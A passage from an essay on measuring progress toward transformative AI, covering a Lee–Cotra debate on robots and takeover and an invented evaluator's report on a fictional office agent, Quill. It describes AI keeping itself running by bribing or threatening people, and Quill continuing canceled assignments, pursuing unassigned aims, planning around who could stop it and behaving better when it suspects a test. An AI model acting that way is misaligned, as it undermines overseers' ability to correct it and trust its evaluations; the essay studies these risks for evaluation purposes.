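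Replacing people altogether would require robots with more general abilities, probably in human form. Lee doubts that today's robots are close. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can pick up an egg without crushing it, which is much harder for robots than dancing. A human body can also work for decades and heal its own cuts, while a robot may need frequent repairs. Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype that matches a person to 100 million or a billion affordable robots.

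Cotra replies that factories are already making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. She suspects that inadequate software is the main reason the robots aren't useful, as it was with self-driving cars. If so, better AI could make existing designs useful quite suddenly, and the remaining question would be how fast production grows.

Doubling robot production every year would help Cotra's forecast only if the robots were also durable or easy to repair. Suppose factories make 10,000 robots this year and double production every year. After ten years they will have made about 10 million, and the total will pass 100 million in year 14. If the robots last for many years, nearly all of the first 10 million will still be working at the end of year ten. If each one lasts only a week, about 100,000 will be working at any time that year.

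Lee also thinks AI would lack practical knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left their machines and textbooks, the rest of us might need decades to restart the chip factories. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know, for example, which settings keep a particular machine from causing a particular fault. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest by experiment. Lee is less sure about the profits, since a factory might not run much faster without its workers.

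AI's progress in 2026 supports Cotra's argument more on know-how than on hardware. Models that can find new weaknesses in ciphers can probably also learn to diagnose a faulty lithography machine, given enough data and time to experiment. That progress is much weaker evidence about how long a motor in a robot's elbow will last. Cotra suggests that highly intelligent AI might avoid the need for such motors by inventing small self-replicating machines based on biology. She doesn't think anyone can be confident that the chance of this is very low. Lee doesn't rule it out either, but he thinks it could take decades.

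Although their forecasts are decades apart, the two largely agree on what to watch. Both would track the number of humanoid robots and the quality of their hands, and Lee would especially watch cost and ease of repair. He would also change his mind if companies began using humanoid robots for more and more jobs, instead of pairing specialized machines with people who do the last 1% of the work.

They also discussed a weaker milestone, in which AI directs people through earpieces and sees through cameras on their heads. Lee thinks AI could run a whole society this way at least a decade before robots could replace the people at a reasonable cost, though he hopes people would refuse. His view supports Cotra's warning that AI could take over before it is self-sufficient.

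Cotra wondered whether a few thousand people might be enough for such a society. Lee thought it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions, because the remaining jobs are scattered around the world. If AI needs a mineral from a mine in Chile, for example, somebody has to be at that mine.

The number of people AI still needs may be a better measure than the milestone. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI takes tens of millions of people, and would like researchers to map the whole supply chain from mines to data centers and track the number as it shrinks. If AI needed a million workers, they could shut it down by refusing to work, but if it needed only a thousand, it might be able to bribe, threaten or persuade enough people to keep it running.

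### How the milestones compare

| Milestone | Relevance to catastrophe | Can outsiders observe it? | Would opponents agree on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task share | Indirect | Partly, from tests and public data | Only after agreeing on a list and on when AI gets credit |
| $100 billion in profits | Very low | Yes, once a company has earned the money | Mostly |
| APS systems | High for AI that seeks power | Hardly | Unlikely |
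| Aguirre's full AGI | Moderate, since it includes autonomy but not goals | Partly, by leaving a system alone | Only in clear cases |
| Agent profiles | Moderate, since they leave out strategic awareness | Mostly, from tools, permissions and records | Roughly, within a level or two |
| Self-sufficient AI | High for extinction, but late for takeover | Partly, by counting the people AI needs | In clear cases, but not during the transition |

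The profit test is the easiest milestone to check but the least relevant to catastrophe, while the APS milestone is almost the reverse. This tradeoff is hard to avoid because nobody can audit a model's intentions the way accountants audit a company's income. Self-sufficient AI is a reasonable compromise for people who worry about extinction, though Cotra expects a period when AI does most of the work and nobody is sure whether the few remaining people are essential.

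A single milestone can work for a specific purpose. The finance ministry can use a task share, and someone who studies extinction can use self-sufficiency. To assess the risk of catastrophe in general, it makes more sense to keep the task share and report autonomy, goals and strategic awareness separately, so that a dispute about whether a system has lasting goals doesn't delay the figure for how much work it can do.

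Separate measures have drawbacks. Newspapers will prefer one date to a page of results, and a company can advertise only its best result. There is also no agreed way to combine the results into a level of risk. A single score doesn't avoid this last problem, because it gives zero weight to every property it leaves out.

### A report on an imagined agent

Suppose a company sells an office agent called Quill, and an outside evaluator reports on it twice, nine months apart. All the figures below are invented.

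| | Measure | March | December |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Task share** | Share of cognitive tasks, weighted by pay | 44% | 46% |
| | Range under stricter and looser rules for credit | 35–58% | 36–60% |
| **Autonomy** | Length of task it completes 80% of the time | 6 hours | 9 hours |
| | Output when people leave a team of agents alone for a month | 5% of normal | 30% of normal |
| | Permission to spend money | None | Up to $5,000 a payment |
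| | Memory between assignments | None | One year |
| **Goals** | Assignments in which it pursued an aim nobody had given it | 0 of 200 | 6 of 200 |
| | Canceled assignments it kept working on | 0 of 200 | 3 of 200 |
| **Strategic awareness** | Plans that took account of who could stop or overrule it | 4 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
| **Reliability of the tests** | Runs in which it suspected a test | 12% | 41% |

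The task share rose by two percentage points, much less than the difference that the rules for credit make. Quill had changed far more than that row alone suggests. The company had given it a memory and a budget, and teams of Quill agents could do much more without people. Quill's reasoning had also started to include who might get in its way.

None of this proves that Quill is dangerous. A good project manager also thinks about who can overrule a plan, so the 31 plans might be signs of better work. The six assignments with an unexplained aim deserve more attention, and the evaluator should describe each one as well as counting them. If Quill misunderstood six different customers, it needs clearer instructions. If it tried to get more computing power in all six cases, it may have a lasting goal, and its new memory and budget would make that goal easier to pursue.

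The March results are also less reassuring than they look. By a standard statistical rule, finding no cases in 200 still allows a true rate of up to about 1.5%. If customers gave Quill a million assignments a month, that rate would mean 15,000 cases a month. In December, Quill suspected a test in 41% of runs and might have behaved better in those, so six cases could be an underestimate.

The evaluator could fill in most rows with existing methods. METR measures task lengths, and Google DeepMind has challenges for situational awareness and stealth. Cotra's test of leaving agents alone would be expensive but not complicated. The rows on goals would be the hardest to fill in, and some evaluators would have no test they trusted. Those evaluators could write "not measured", so that forecasters using the report would know they were guessing about Quill's goals.
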